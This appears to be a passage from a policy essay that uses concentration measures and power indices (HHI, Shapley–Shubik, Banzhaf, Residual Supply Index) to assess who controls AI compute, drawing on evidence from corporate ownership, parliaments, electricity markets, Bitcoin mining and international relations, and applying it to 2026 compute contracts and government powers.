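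Leech later collected the 1985–86 shareholdings of 444 large British companies, none with a majority shareholder, to test the indices against actual control. His evidence of control came from practitioners and earlier case studies. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had studied American corporations in the 1920s through contested votes, press reports and the opinion of Wall Street, and concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough for working control. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with at least 30%.

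From this evidence Leech derived six criteria for the largest shareholder's index:

- It should vary between companies.
- It should rise with the holder's own share and usually fall as the second-largest share grows.
- Above a 30% share, it should almost always be close to 1.
- Between 20 and 30%, it should often be close to 1.
- Between 15 and 20%, it should sometimes be close to 1.
- Below 15%, it should virtually never be close to 1.

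The data omit holdings below 0.25%, so he calculated each index twice, once assuming the missing shares were held in blocks of 0.25% and once assuming they were spread among infinitely many holders. The ranges in the table come from these two calculations.

| Largest share | Companies | Median Shapley–Shubik | Median normalised Banzhaf | Companies with Banzhaf above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 19 | 0.72 | 1 | 18 |
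| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85–0.91 | 14–15 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0.37–0.46 | 7–14 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0.22–0.30 | 0–3 |
| Below 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0.09–0.15 | 0 |

The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index exceeded 0.9 in only three or four companies, and in each of them that shareholder held more than 40% of the shares. Leech rejected the index as an empirical measure of shareholder power but found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

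The verdict on the Banzhaf index seems too favourable. The index exceeded 0.9 in 32 or 33 of the 49 companies whose largest shareholder held more than 30%, which is about two thirds rather than "almost always". Where the largest shareholder held between 20 and 30%, it did so in 8 to 16% of companies, which is hardly "often". Leech expected exceptions where the largest shareholder faced other large holders, but such companies were common. The second-largest holder had more than 10% in 18 of the 30 companies where the largest held between 30 and 40%.

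The criteria also depend mostly on the size of the largest share. A crude rule that any holder above 30% has control would satisfy the third criterion perfectly. The test can therefore show that an index disagrees with expert opinion, but not that it improves on using the largest share alone.

Pairs of companies with similar leaders are more informative. In the table, the HHIs are lower bounds calculated from the holdings that Leech lists.

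| Company | Two largest shares | Leader-to-runner-up ratio | HHI, at least | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2%, 3.46% | 6.4 | 510 | 0.28 | 0.98–1 |
| Securicor | 31.6%, 7.3% | 4.3 | 1,110 | 0.45 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Bulgin | 31.0%, 22.2% | 1.4 | 1,490 | 0.36 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Liberty | 22.6%, 22.6% | 1.0 | 1,160 | 0.25 | 0.20–0.23 |

Sun Life has the lowest HHI of the four companies, but its largest shareholder has the most control by the Banzhaf index. Liberty's HHI is about twice as high because it has two large shareholders, but they obstruct each other. The leader-to-runner-up ratio ranks the four companies in the same order as the Banzhaf index and needs only two figures.

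The ratio misleads when the leader is small. At Berisford, the largest holder had 5.8% and the next had 2.0%, a ratio of 2.9. The leader's Banzhaf index was 0.08 if the missing shares were assumed to be in small blocks and 0.53 if they were assumed to be scattered. Analysts of compute also know little about the smallest holders, so they would face the same uncertainty with a leader of that size.

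Leech based his conclusion on the assumption that good corporate governance stops a large shareholder from taking private benefits, so a vote settles company policy rather than dividing a prize. If the vote were about dividing the profits, he noted, an index near 1 would absurdly imply that a large minority shareholder could expropriate the majority. A decisive strategic advantage is the power to do something like that. His evidence therefore favours the Banzhaf index for measuring influence over a shared decision where the law protects the losers, but it is of little use for judging a leader that wants to dispossess them.

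### Largest share, HHI and Banzhaf index as predictors of company value

Soboleva (2009), in *The Role of Ownership Concentration Measures in Exploring the Ownership*, compared the measures by how well they explain what a company is worth. Her sample was 575 large British public companies in July 2008, in which the largest shareholder held 19% on average. The outcome was Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets (she used their book value). She ran regressions with three different sets of controls, drawn from variables such as size, debt and industry, and added one ownership measure at a time. The table gives the percentage of the variation in Tobin's Q that each regression explains.

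| Controls | No ownership measure | With largest share | With HHI | With largest holder's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 31.7 | 33.0 | 32.7 | 32.1 |
| Second set | 15.9 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Third set | 22.7 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 23.9 |

The largest share, the simplest of the three measures, did better than the HHI every time. The two are nearly interchangeable in this sample, with a correlation of 0.95. The Banzhaf index has a correlation of only 0.60 with the largest share, so it contains different information, but it helped most with only one set of controls.

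These differences are small. No measure added even two percentage points, and the choice of controls mattered far more. Soboleva also did not correct for reverse causation, which could arise if investors buy large stakes in companies that are already doing well. A company's value is an indirect sign of control, because a powerful shareholder might raise it by supervising managers or lower it by looting the company.

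Other researchers disagree with Leech about the two power indices. By Soboleva's account, Prigge (2007) found that the Shapley–Shubik index matched a separate reference measure of influence slightly better than the Banzhaf index did. Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004) also found it better at revealing a link between ownership and performance. Crama and colleagues (2003), however, found that an index based on Banzhaf's had a stronger relationship with share prices than the HHI did. Research on shareholding therefore doesn't settle which power index to use, but it gives some reason to doubt that the HHI adds anything to the leader's share.

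### Counting parties by seats or by power

Political scientists use the HHI in the form of the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed in 1979. This is the effective number of holders applied to seats in a parliament. When one party has a majority, the effective number can still be three, although only the majority party matters for forming a government.

Dumont and Caulier (2005), in *The Effective Number of Relevant Parties*, kept the formula but replaced each party's seat share with its normalised Banzhaf index. When one party has a majority, its index is 1 and all the others are 0, so the new count is exactly 1. Caulier (2010), in *On the Measurement of Fragmentation*, justifies this on the grounds that parties bargain over coalitions, and very different seat distributions can produce the same set of winning coalitions.

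All the parliaments in the table have an effective number of 3 by seats.

| Seats (%) | Count by seats | Count by power |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 45, 29, 21, 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 48, 23, 21, 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 48, 32, and twenty parties with 1 each | 3.0 | 1.004 |
| 53, 15, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, the largest party is nearly a dictator despite lacking a majority. With 48% of the seats, it can reach a majority with any three of the small parties, while the 32% party needs nineteen of them. But this result depends on the Banzhaf assumption that the small parties decide independently. The leader's Shapley–Shubik index is 0.78, which would give a count of 1.6.

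Taagepera had judged how many parties were relevant in ten invented parliaments. Dumont and Caulier report that his judgements have a correlation of about 0.9 with their count and about 0.5 with the count by seats. This evidence is weak because it rests on one expert's judgement of ten hypothetical cases.

Their evidence from real cabinets is better. They looked at twelve west European countries from 1945 to 1999 and left out parliaments with a majority party. None of the 163 cabinets formed directly after an election included a dummy. A larger set of 300 cabinets, which adds those formed between elections, included 3 of 101 dummies.

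A power index would predict this, but the dummies' small size may be a simpler explanation. They had 2.5% of the seats on average, and larger parties might ignore parties that small even when their seats could complete a majority. A sharper test would compare dummies with pivotal parties of the same size, but Dumont and Caulier do not report one.

They also describe how a party can matter without joining a coalition. In Austria in the 1990s, the other parties considered the far-right Freedom Party unfit for government, but it had enough seats that the two main parties could govern only with each other. It had power to block but none to join, and a single index merges the two. A compute holder that no one will accept as an ally could similarly push its rivals into coalitions they would not otherwise choose.

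*How We Count Counts* (Kline, 2008) measured how often the two counts diverge, using 329 elections in 24 countries since the Second World War. The average was 3.41 parties by seats and 2.83 by power. The counts had a correlation of 0.84, but in single elections they differed by −3.8 to 3.9 parties.

Nearly half of the elections fell into two clusters. In 92 elections (28%), one party had a majority, so the count by power was 1, and the count by seats was on average 1.26 parties higher. In another 61, three parties shared all the power equally, so the count by power was 3, while the count by seats ranged from about 2 to 4.

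In 36 of those 61 elections, there were two large parties and a small one that could give either a majority. Austria's 1970 election, for example, produced seat shares of 49.1, 47.9 and 3.0%. The count by seats was 2.12, only slightly more than for two equal parties, although the smallest party could decide who governed. Averages over time hide much of the difference between the counts by seats and by power. When the largest party alternates between a bare majority and just missing one, the count by power moves between 1 and 3 while the count by seats barely changes.

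Kline thought the count by power suited questions about a single parliament better, such as how long a cabinet will last, and the count by seats suited long-run questions better, such as electoral volatility. He did not test either claim against outcomes, so his comparison shows that the choice of count often matters, but not which count predicts better.

The few direct tests in legislatures have mixed results. According to Leech, William Riker studied members of the French National Assembly who changed parties in 1953–54 and found that they had not moved to where the Shapley–Shubik index gave them more power. Steven Brams later compared the indices with the outcomes of disagreements between the two houses of the US Congress, and found that the Banzhaf index fitted the houses' relative power better.

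The two counts also differ for chip owners. If the small owners act independently, the effective number of owners is about 3 by the normalised Banzhaf index and about 8 by the HHI. For states, the effective number is 1 by the Banzhaf index and at most 1.9 by the HHI. The evidence from parliaments supports using the lower numbers for questions about who can form a majority, provided that a majority of compute confers something like the right to govern.

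### Electricity: can demand be met without one firm?

Electricity regulators use a form of pivotality that involves no votes. A supplier is pivotal if the others cannot meet customers' demand at a given moment without it, which lets it set the price for the shortfall. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American wholesale power, has used a pivotal-supplier test since 2004, alongside a test of whether a seller has at least 20% of the market.

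The Residual Supply Index turns this yes-or-no test into a scale:

RSI = (total capacity − the firm's capacity) / demand

A value below 1 means that the firm is pivotal. Suppose five firms have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 gigawatts of capacity.

| | Demand of 60 gigawatts | Demand of 80 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| HHI of capacity | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| RSI of the largest firm | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| RSI of the second-largest | 1.25 | 0.94 |
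| RSI of the third-largest | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Pivotal firms | none | the largest two |

The HHI of capacity is the same on a mild day, when no firm is indispensable, as on a hot day, when two firms are.

The index has a direct link to price margins in the Cournot model. Suppose every rival is already producing all it can. The remaining firm then supplies a fraction 1 − RSI of demand, so with a demand elasticity of ε its margin is

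(P − c) / P = (1 − RSI) / ε

A fall in the index from 0.94 to 0.88 doubles the margin. Households and factories hardly reduce their electricity use from one hour to the next, so ε is very small and even a slightly pivotal firm can charge high prices.

Anjali Sheffrin, an economist at California's grid operator, developed the index after the state's power crisis of 2000–01. She found that hourly price mark-ups rose as the index fell. She proposed that the largest supplier's index should be 1.1 or more in at least 95% of hours. The margin above 1 allows for firms that can raise prices without being strictly pivotal.

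This supports pivotality as a predictor, but the comparison puts the HHI at a disadvantage. Capacity shares change over months or years, so an HHI of capacity cannot explain why a price rises at six in the evening. The Residual Supply Index can explain such a rise because its denominator is demand. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Christopher Knittel argued in *Market Power in Electricity Markets* (1999) that concentration measures fail in this industry partly because they ignore how demand and rivals' output respond to price.

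In voting theory, a pivotal supplier is a holder with a veto. If demand is a fraction q of total capacity, a supplier is pivotal when its share exceeds 1 − q, which is also the condition for a veto at a quota of q. The index therefore measures the power to block, and a supplier that can cause a blackout by withholding electricity may be unable to do anything without the others.

The same calculation works for rented compute. If customers needed 90% of the world's AI chips, Google, with 25%, would have an index of 0.83, Microsoft 0.92, and Amazon and Meta 0.98 each, so all four would be pivotal. If customers needed only 70%, none would be pivotal. The comparison with electricity is imperfect because these companies use much of their compute themselves instead of renting it out, and because a training run, unlike a hospital's lighting, can be postponed.

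Regulators have also extended the test to small groups. PJM, which runs the largest American power market, checks whether it can meet a need without a given supplier and the two largest others. In the example with demand of 60 gigawatts, no firm is pivotal alone, but only 45 gigawatts remain without the largest two. PJM's version fits the concern that two or three compute holders could act together. Like the smallest majority coalition, it does not require evidence that they have agreed to do so.

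### Mining pools: half of the computing power

Bitcoin is a rare case where a majority of computing power has a direct technical effect. Specialised computers, called miners, compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger, and each miner's chance of adding the next block equals its share of the total computing power. If two versions of the ledger conflict, the network accepts the one that took more computing work to build. Someone who can privately build a version with more work can spend coins and then replace the record of the payment.

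Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, worked out the odds in the system's 2008 design paper. An attacker with a share w below one half, starting z blocks behind, eventually catches up with a probability of

(w / (1 − w))^z

An attacker with a share of one half or more always catches up. The ratio inside the brackets is also the Shapley–Shubik index of one large holder in an ocean of small ones, so the index equals the chance that an attacker one block behind catches up. The formulas match by coincidence, but this gives the index an exact physical interpretation in one real system.

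| Attacker's share | HHI if the others are tiny | Shapley–Shubik index | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 900 | 0.43 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1,600 | 0.67 | 9% |
| 45% | 2,025 | 0.82 | 30% |
| 51% | 2,601 | 1 | 100% |

Most miners join pools, which combine their work and divide the rewards. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.io briefly passed half of Bitcoin's computing power. Its members owned their machines, and many moved to other pools. In July the operator pledged to keep its share below 40%. No known attack on Bitcoin's ledger resulted from the pool's majority.

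The measures would have reacted very differently to such an event. Suppose the leading pool grows from 49 to 51% while every other pool has 1%.

| Measure | Leader at 49% | Leader at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 2,452 | 2,650 |
| Effective number, entropy | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Smallest majority coalition | 3 | 1 |

Only the size of the smallest majority coalition reflects the change that alarmed Bitcoin's users. The HHI and entropy barely move, although entropy is a common measure of how decentralised a blockchain is.

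Bitcoin also has thresholds below half. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed in *Majority Is Not Enough* (2013) that a pool can earn more than its fair share by hiding the blocks it finds and releasing them at chosen moments, so that other miners waste their work. This is always profitable for a pool with more than a third of the computing power, and it can be profitable for one with a quarter if half of the other miners build on its block when two blocks tie. The quota therefore depends on the attack, even when the rules are fully known.

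GHash.io's majority also dissolved within weeks because its members could leave with a few keystrokes and had reason to, since a successful attack might have destroyed the value of their coins and machines. A pool's share measures the computing power its operator can direct today but doesn't measure how long members will allow it. The same problem arises for AI compute when one company rents chips to another, although moving a large training cluster takes much longer than changing pools.

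### Concentration, parity and war

Students of international relations have used concentration indices for half a century. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), James Lee Ray and J. David Singer proposed an index that adjusts the sum of squared shares for the number of states, N:

CON = √[(s₁² + … + sₙ² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

It is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. The adjustment separates markets X and Y, which have the same HHI. X, with its 52% leader, scores 0.50, and Y, with its three equal leaders, scores 0.20.

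The drawback is that the analyst must decide which states to include. If Y gains twenty states with almost no power, its index rises from 0.20 to 0.50, although the large states are unchanged. Researchers usually include only the great powers, and historians broadly agree on which states those are. There is no such agreement about which holders of compute to count.

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used the index in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They found that greater concentration of power went with more war among the major powers in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

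Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) later found that major-power wars began most often at intermediate levels of concentration. This could partly explain the reversal. If the frequency of war rises and then falls as concentration increases, data from one period may cover only the rise and data from another only the fall, and linear regressions on the two periods would then give opposite signs.

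In *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* (1993), Mansfield compared concentration with polarity, the number of especially powerful states. A world with two great powers is bipolar whether they are equal or one is three times as strong as the other, so polarity doesn't measure inequality among the leading states. He found that the two concepts differ substantially and that concentration is generally more useful for explaining war. Scholars also disagree about how many poles existed at a given date, so their results depend on whose list they use.

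A. F. K. Organski's power-transition theory compares the leading state with its challenger and leaves out the overall distribution of power. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler counted two countries as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's national product, which is a leader-to-runner-up ratio of 1.25 or less. They examined 20 periods in the relations between the strongest contenders.

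| Relation between the two countries | Periods without war | Periods with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

War occurred only when the two countries were near parity and one was passing the other. A ratio near 1 was not enough by itself, so the direction of change mattered, as it does in the growth models. But five periods of war among a few countries are little evidence for a theory, and half of the overtakings were peaceful. National product is also a debatable measure of strength, and using a composite that includes armies and steel production can change when one country is judged to have passed another.

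By this threshold, the United States and China are far from parity in compute, with a ratio between 3 and 7. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at 1.10, are well within the threshold. But the theory predicts war, which differs from domination. A state with an overwhelming lead may get its way without fighting, so the peace that a measure predicts at high concentration might be submission, and low rates of war in such periods don't show that the weaker states were safe.

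Britain's Naval Defence Act of 1889 adopted an explicit test of dominance, the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined. In terms of shares, the condition is s₁ ≥ s₂ + s₃. This is stricter than requiring the leader to match the runner-up and looser than requiring it to exceed all its rivals combined, because it allows for an alliance of two rivals but no more.

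| Compute holders | Leader | Next two combined | Meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 72% | at most 28% | yes |
| Chip owners | 25% | about 29.5% | no |
| Five laboratories | 28.4% | 45.2% | no |

The standard was a spending target, and no one has shown that meeting it prevented a war. The relevant coalition can also change quickly. In 1889 Britain had the French and Russian navies in mind. By 1907 it had settled its main colonial disputes with both countries, and Germany had become its principal rival. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, announced a new aim of having 60% more modern battleships than Germany. Britain had replaced a ratio of 1 against two rivals with a ratio of 1.6 against one, mainly because it had changed its view of who might fight on which side.

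## Which compute coalitions have formed, and who can command the chips

Command over AI chips is less clear than Britain's command over its own battleships, because one company may use a chip, another may own it, and the government of the country where it is located may have power over both. A power index credits each chip to one holder, assumes that this holder can commit it to any coalition, and treats every coalition as possible. The contracts and agreements of 2026 give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

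### Who can take back a rented chip

Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's principal suppliers in 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Several of these suppliers develop rival models. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because it published an IPO prospectus in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the terms of the deals named in the prospectus, including these five.

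| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Term | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 114.5 | to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Amazon | at least 110 | to April 2036 | Anthropic, on the same condition |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | to May 2033 | Anthropic, on the same condition or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom | about 161.2 | five-year leases | either side, after a default |
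| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft cover when Anthropic may leave, but it is less clear when those suppliers could lawfully withdraw. Anthropic warns investors of the harm if its outside compute is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Guaranteed payments give a supplier good reason to keep the chips running. But the supplier controls the building, the electricity and the network connection, so it could probably cut off access within hours, while a court might take months to order a remedy.

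SpaceX has the clearest right to take its compute back. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic and, weeks later, about 110,000 to Google (Fortune, 2026). According to Gizmodo, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the Anthropic agreement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX's June prospectus allowed an earlier exit: either side could give notice from about August and leave by early November 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX and Anthropic later enlarged the deal and moved the earliest notice date to January 2027.

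Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the two agreements could now end in early April and late May 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts the dates about a month later. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, either side can give notice on Google's contract after 31 December 2026, so it could end around the start of April 2027.

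Musk has also claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not mention this condition. If the contract does not include it, SpaceX has to wait out the notice period. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting suggested that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report of a cancellation.

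SpaceX and Anthropic would both suffer from a break. One customer, whom Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips quickly. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), it has $213.8 billion of other commitments that are conditional or that one side can end, but it expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

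The indices depend heavily on who is credited with these chips. The table starts from the medians for the five laboratories at the end of 2025 and moves 325,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. This counts each rented chip as one H100e, the minimum for the Nvidia models involved.

| Rented chips credited to | HHI | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, the owner | 2,219 | 30% | 30% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
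| Anthropic, the tenant | 2,375 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

With the chips, Anthropic can form a majority of the five laboratories' compute with either OpenAI or DeepMind, and Meta and SpaceXAI become dummies, meaning that their compute never decides whether a coalition has a majority. The HHI rises by only 7%. The example combines stocks from 2025 with a contract from 2026, so it is not an estimate of any laboratory's current power. But it shows that the same laboratory could have an index of 33% for a contest next month and 13% for one that starts after a notice period.

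A tenant also has some command over the chips, because it decides what they do from day to day. Anthropic pools its compute across all its work, and Tom's Hardware calculates that about two thirds or more of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic could presumably move much of the rest to research by turning customers away.

Anthropic has less freedom with the compute that cloud companies use to serve its models to their own customers, and may have no operational control over it. Epoch AI estimates that this compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. OpenAI is in the same position with the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from serving those models, which strengthens the case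 for crediting the chips to Microsoft.

Epoch AI notes that outside investors or data-centre developers partly own some of the sites it credits to xAI, and will partly own Meta's planned Hyperion site. Some companies have pledged clusters as collateral for loans, so a lender might gain control of a cluster if the company defaults.

Google and Amazon rent chips to Anthropic and hold shares in it, but the shares have no votes, so the two companies' influence over Anthropic comes from the chips. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders are therefore a dictator in a majority game among shareholders, although a separate trust has a large say in choosing the directors.

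### What a government can order

Crediting the United States with 72% of the world's compute assumes that its government could direct the companies that own the chips. Its broadest legal power to do so comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to fill national defence orders before others. Companies normally have 10 to 15 working days to accept or reject such an order, so this could be faster than a 90-day notice period.

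In 2020 Donald Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report large training runs and computing clusters, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions on military use. None of these cases moved AI chips from one user to another. An order to hand over whole data centres would probably face a legal challenge, and engineers would still have to move models and data before the government's chosen laboratory could use the chips.

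Export controls give Washington power over chips that have not yet been exported. In April 2025 the government required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed course that summer. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the faster H200 in return for a 25% cut. The controls have also reached beyond China. Biden's diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

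These controls change a country's share slowly because they leave the chips it already has in place. Cutting off a remote user can be much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under European sanctions, and restored them within days after Nayara went to court. That case involved office software and email, but a cloud company could cut off access to AI chips in the same way.

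The Chinese government has less compute to direct but more practice in directing companies. Epoch AI's figures for China count the chips of private and state companies, not chips the government owns. Even so, officials have strongly influenced which chips these companies buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Both orders were meant to reduce dependence on American suppliers, though they probably also reduced computing power in the short run. They are good evidence that Beijing can control which chips are bought, but weaker evidence that it could combine Chinese companies' compute in one national project.

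Smaller host countries also have some power over the chips on their soil. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that these countries can tax data centres, regulate them and require foreign operators to work with local partners. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. But a host does not automatically control the models on its territory, and foreign suppliers can withhold the updates that keep those models competitive.

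A state can also destroy compute that it cannot command. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Shares of compute measured just before such an attack would be a poor guide to how much each party could use afterwards.

### Renting, restraint and pooling

In a power index, a coalition is a set of holders whose weights are added together. Only pooling fits this definition, because the partners put their chips under one command for one project. AI companies worked together in other ways in 2026.

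| Arrangement | What the partners share | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | chips in return for money | the tenant gains use for a time and the owner gives it up |
| Joint venture | ownership and cost of a site | depends on who gets to use the site |
| Agreed restraint | rules, audits or a slower pace | none of the partners gains any |
| Pooling | chips for one project | one project can use the combined total |

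Companies may rent compute even to their enemies. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and three months later SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with compute. In posts quoted by Willison, Musk explained that SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to a newer site. Google described its rental as bridge capacity for its business customers, according to The Next Web. Neither deal commits the companies to help each other against anyone else.

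The best-known joint commitments of the year concerned restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

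A laboratory can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to slow down itself. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will host the evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If all five laboratories took that position, any one of them could veto a slowdown, SpaceXAI as easily as OpenAI. Each would have a Shapley–Shubik index of one fifth, whatever its share of compute.

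On 29 September Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These companies include most of the leading American laboratories and the main supplier of their chips, but signing does not make them a winning coalition, because the accord does not pool their compute. Nor do the promises about evaluators or the rental deals. The companies still train separate models and compete for the same customers.

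American antitrust law makes some coalitions harder to form than others. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If an agreement between competitors only limits output, courts usually condemn it without weighing its benefits. A pact to train smaller models or delay releases might fall under that rule. Shared safety standards are more likely to be upheld, because courts normally weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Courts would treat a research joint venture that pooled chips the same way, while the antitrust agencies would apply their HHI thresholds to a merger.

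The government can loosen these limits through the Defense Production Act, which allows it to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. If a national emergency led the government to back a joint AI project, a coalition that the law now discourages could quickly become feasible. An index that rules out pooling compute among American companies is therefore reasonable for ordinary commercial rivalry but not for a serious conflict between states.

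### Coalitions of states

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that the United States and other democracies form a loose network that combines their geography, electricity generation, capital and supply-chain strengths. The proposal does not include a common stock of chips. Companies would build and own most of the data centres, while governments would speed up permits, coordinate their reviews of foreign investment, and perhaps give members better access to exported chips.

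They argue that if opposition and grid queues slow American data centre construction, allied sites could keep new compute out of authoritarian countries. Including India, the proposed partners generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. They modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and found that a one-year delay in the United States would cost about $550 million, compared with about $440 million if the price of electricity doubled. The United States ranks second among the ten countries they compare, behind the Emirates, but a year's delay would drop it to fifth. They acknowledge that many of the inputs are contestable and consider the trends more reliable than the exact figures.

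Such a network could make compute look less concentrated while bringing its members closer together. Suppose American companies moved a tenth of the world's compute from the United States to allied countries. The share located in the United States would fall from 72% to 62%, and the HHI would fall from at least 5,284 to at most 4,728, though the same companies would still own the same chips. Whether the move weakened the US government would depend on whether it could still direct those companies abroad and whether the host governments would let it.

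States have started some joint projects, but they are small or slow. The European Union and its member states share the cost of supercomputers through EuroHPC. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. All five would have only slightly more chips than SpaceX agreed to rent to Anthropic and Google. More than a year after the gigafactories were announced, no construction had begun, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

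France and the United Arab Emirates plan a joint data centre costing more than $30 billion. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative brings partners together to secure the AI supply chain but does not create a shared pool of chips.

Some governments want to depend less on Washington. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider worries about American reliability understandable but argue that middle powers would still need American technology and capital. Compute shares partly support this argument. All countries except the United States and China host only about 18% of the world's AI compute, and adding China brings the total to 28%, so no coalition without the United States comes close to half. If a coalition needed 75%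 of compute to prevail, other countries could block the United States only by keeping at least 25 of those 28 points out of its reach. A few small countries could therefore end the blockade by siding with the United States.

However, a country can have leverage without being near any such quota. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosting compute with membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit share could impose real costs if its holder could credibly take it offline. Under the Residual Supply Index, a bloc with 5% of the chips is pivotal if users need more than 95% of them. Anthropic says that demand for its services has consistently exceeded its compute, so even a small loss could matter to the market. Such a loss would raise prices and delay work, but it would fall far short of overpowering the United States.

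### Machines, factories and memory

The strongest leverage outside the United States is over the supply of future chips. Making advanced AI chips requires machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Yet a list of states by installed compute gives little weight to the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

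Producing new chips resembles a vote that requires unanimity. If American designs, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are all indispensable, each of the three countries has a veto and a Shapley–Shubik index of one third. In the game based on installed chips, the United States has an index of 1 and the other two have 0.

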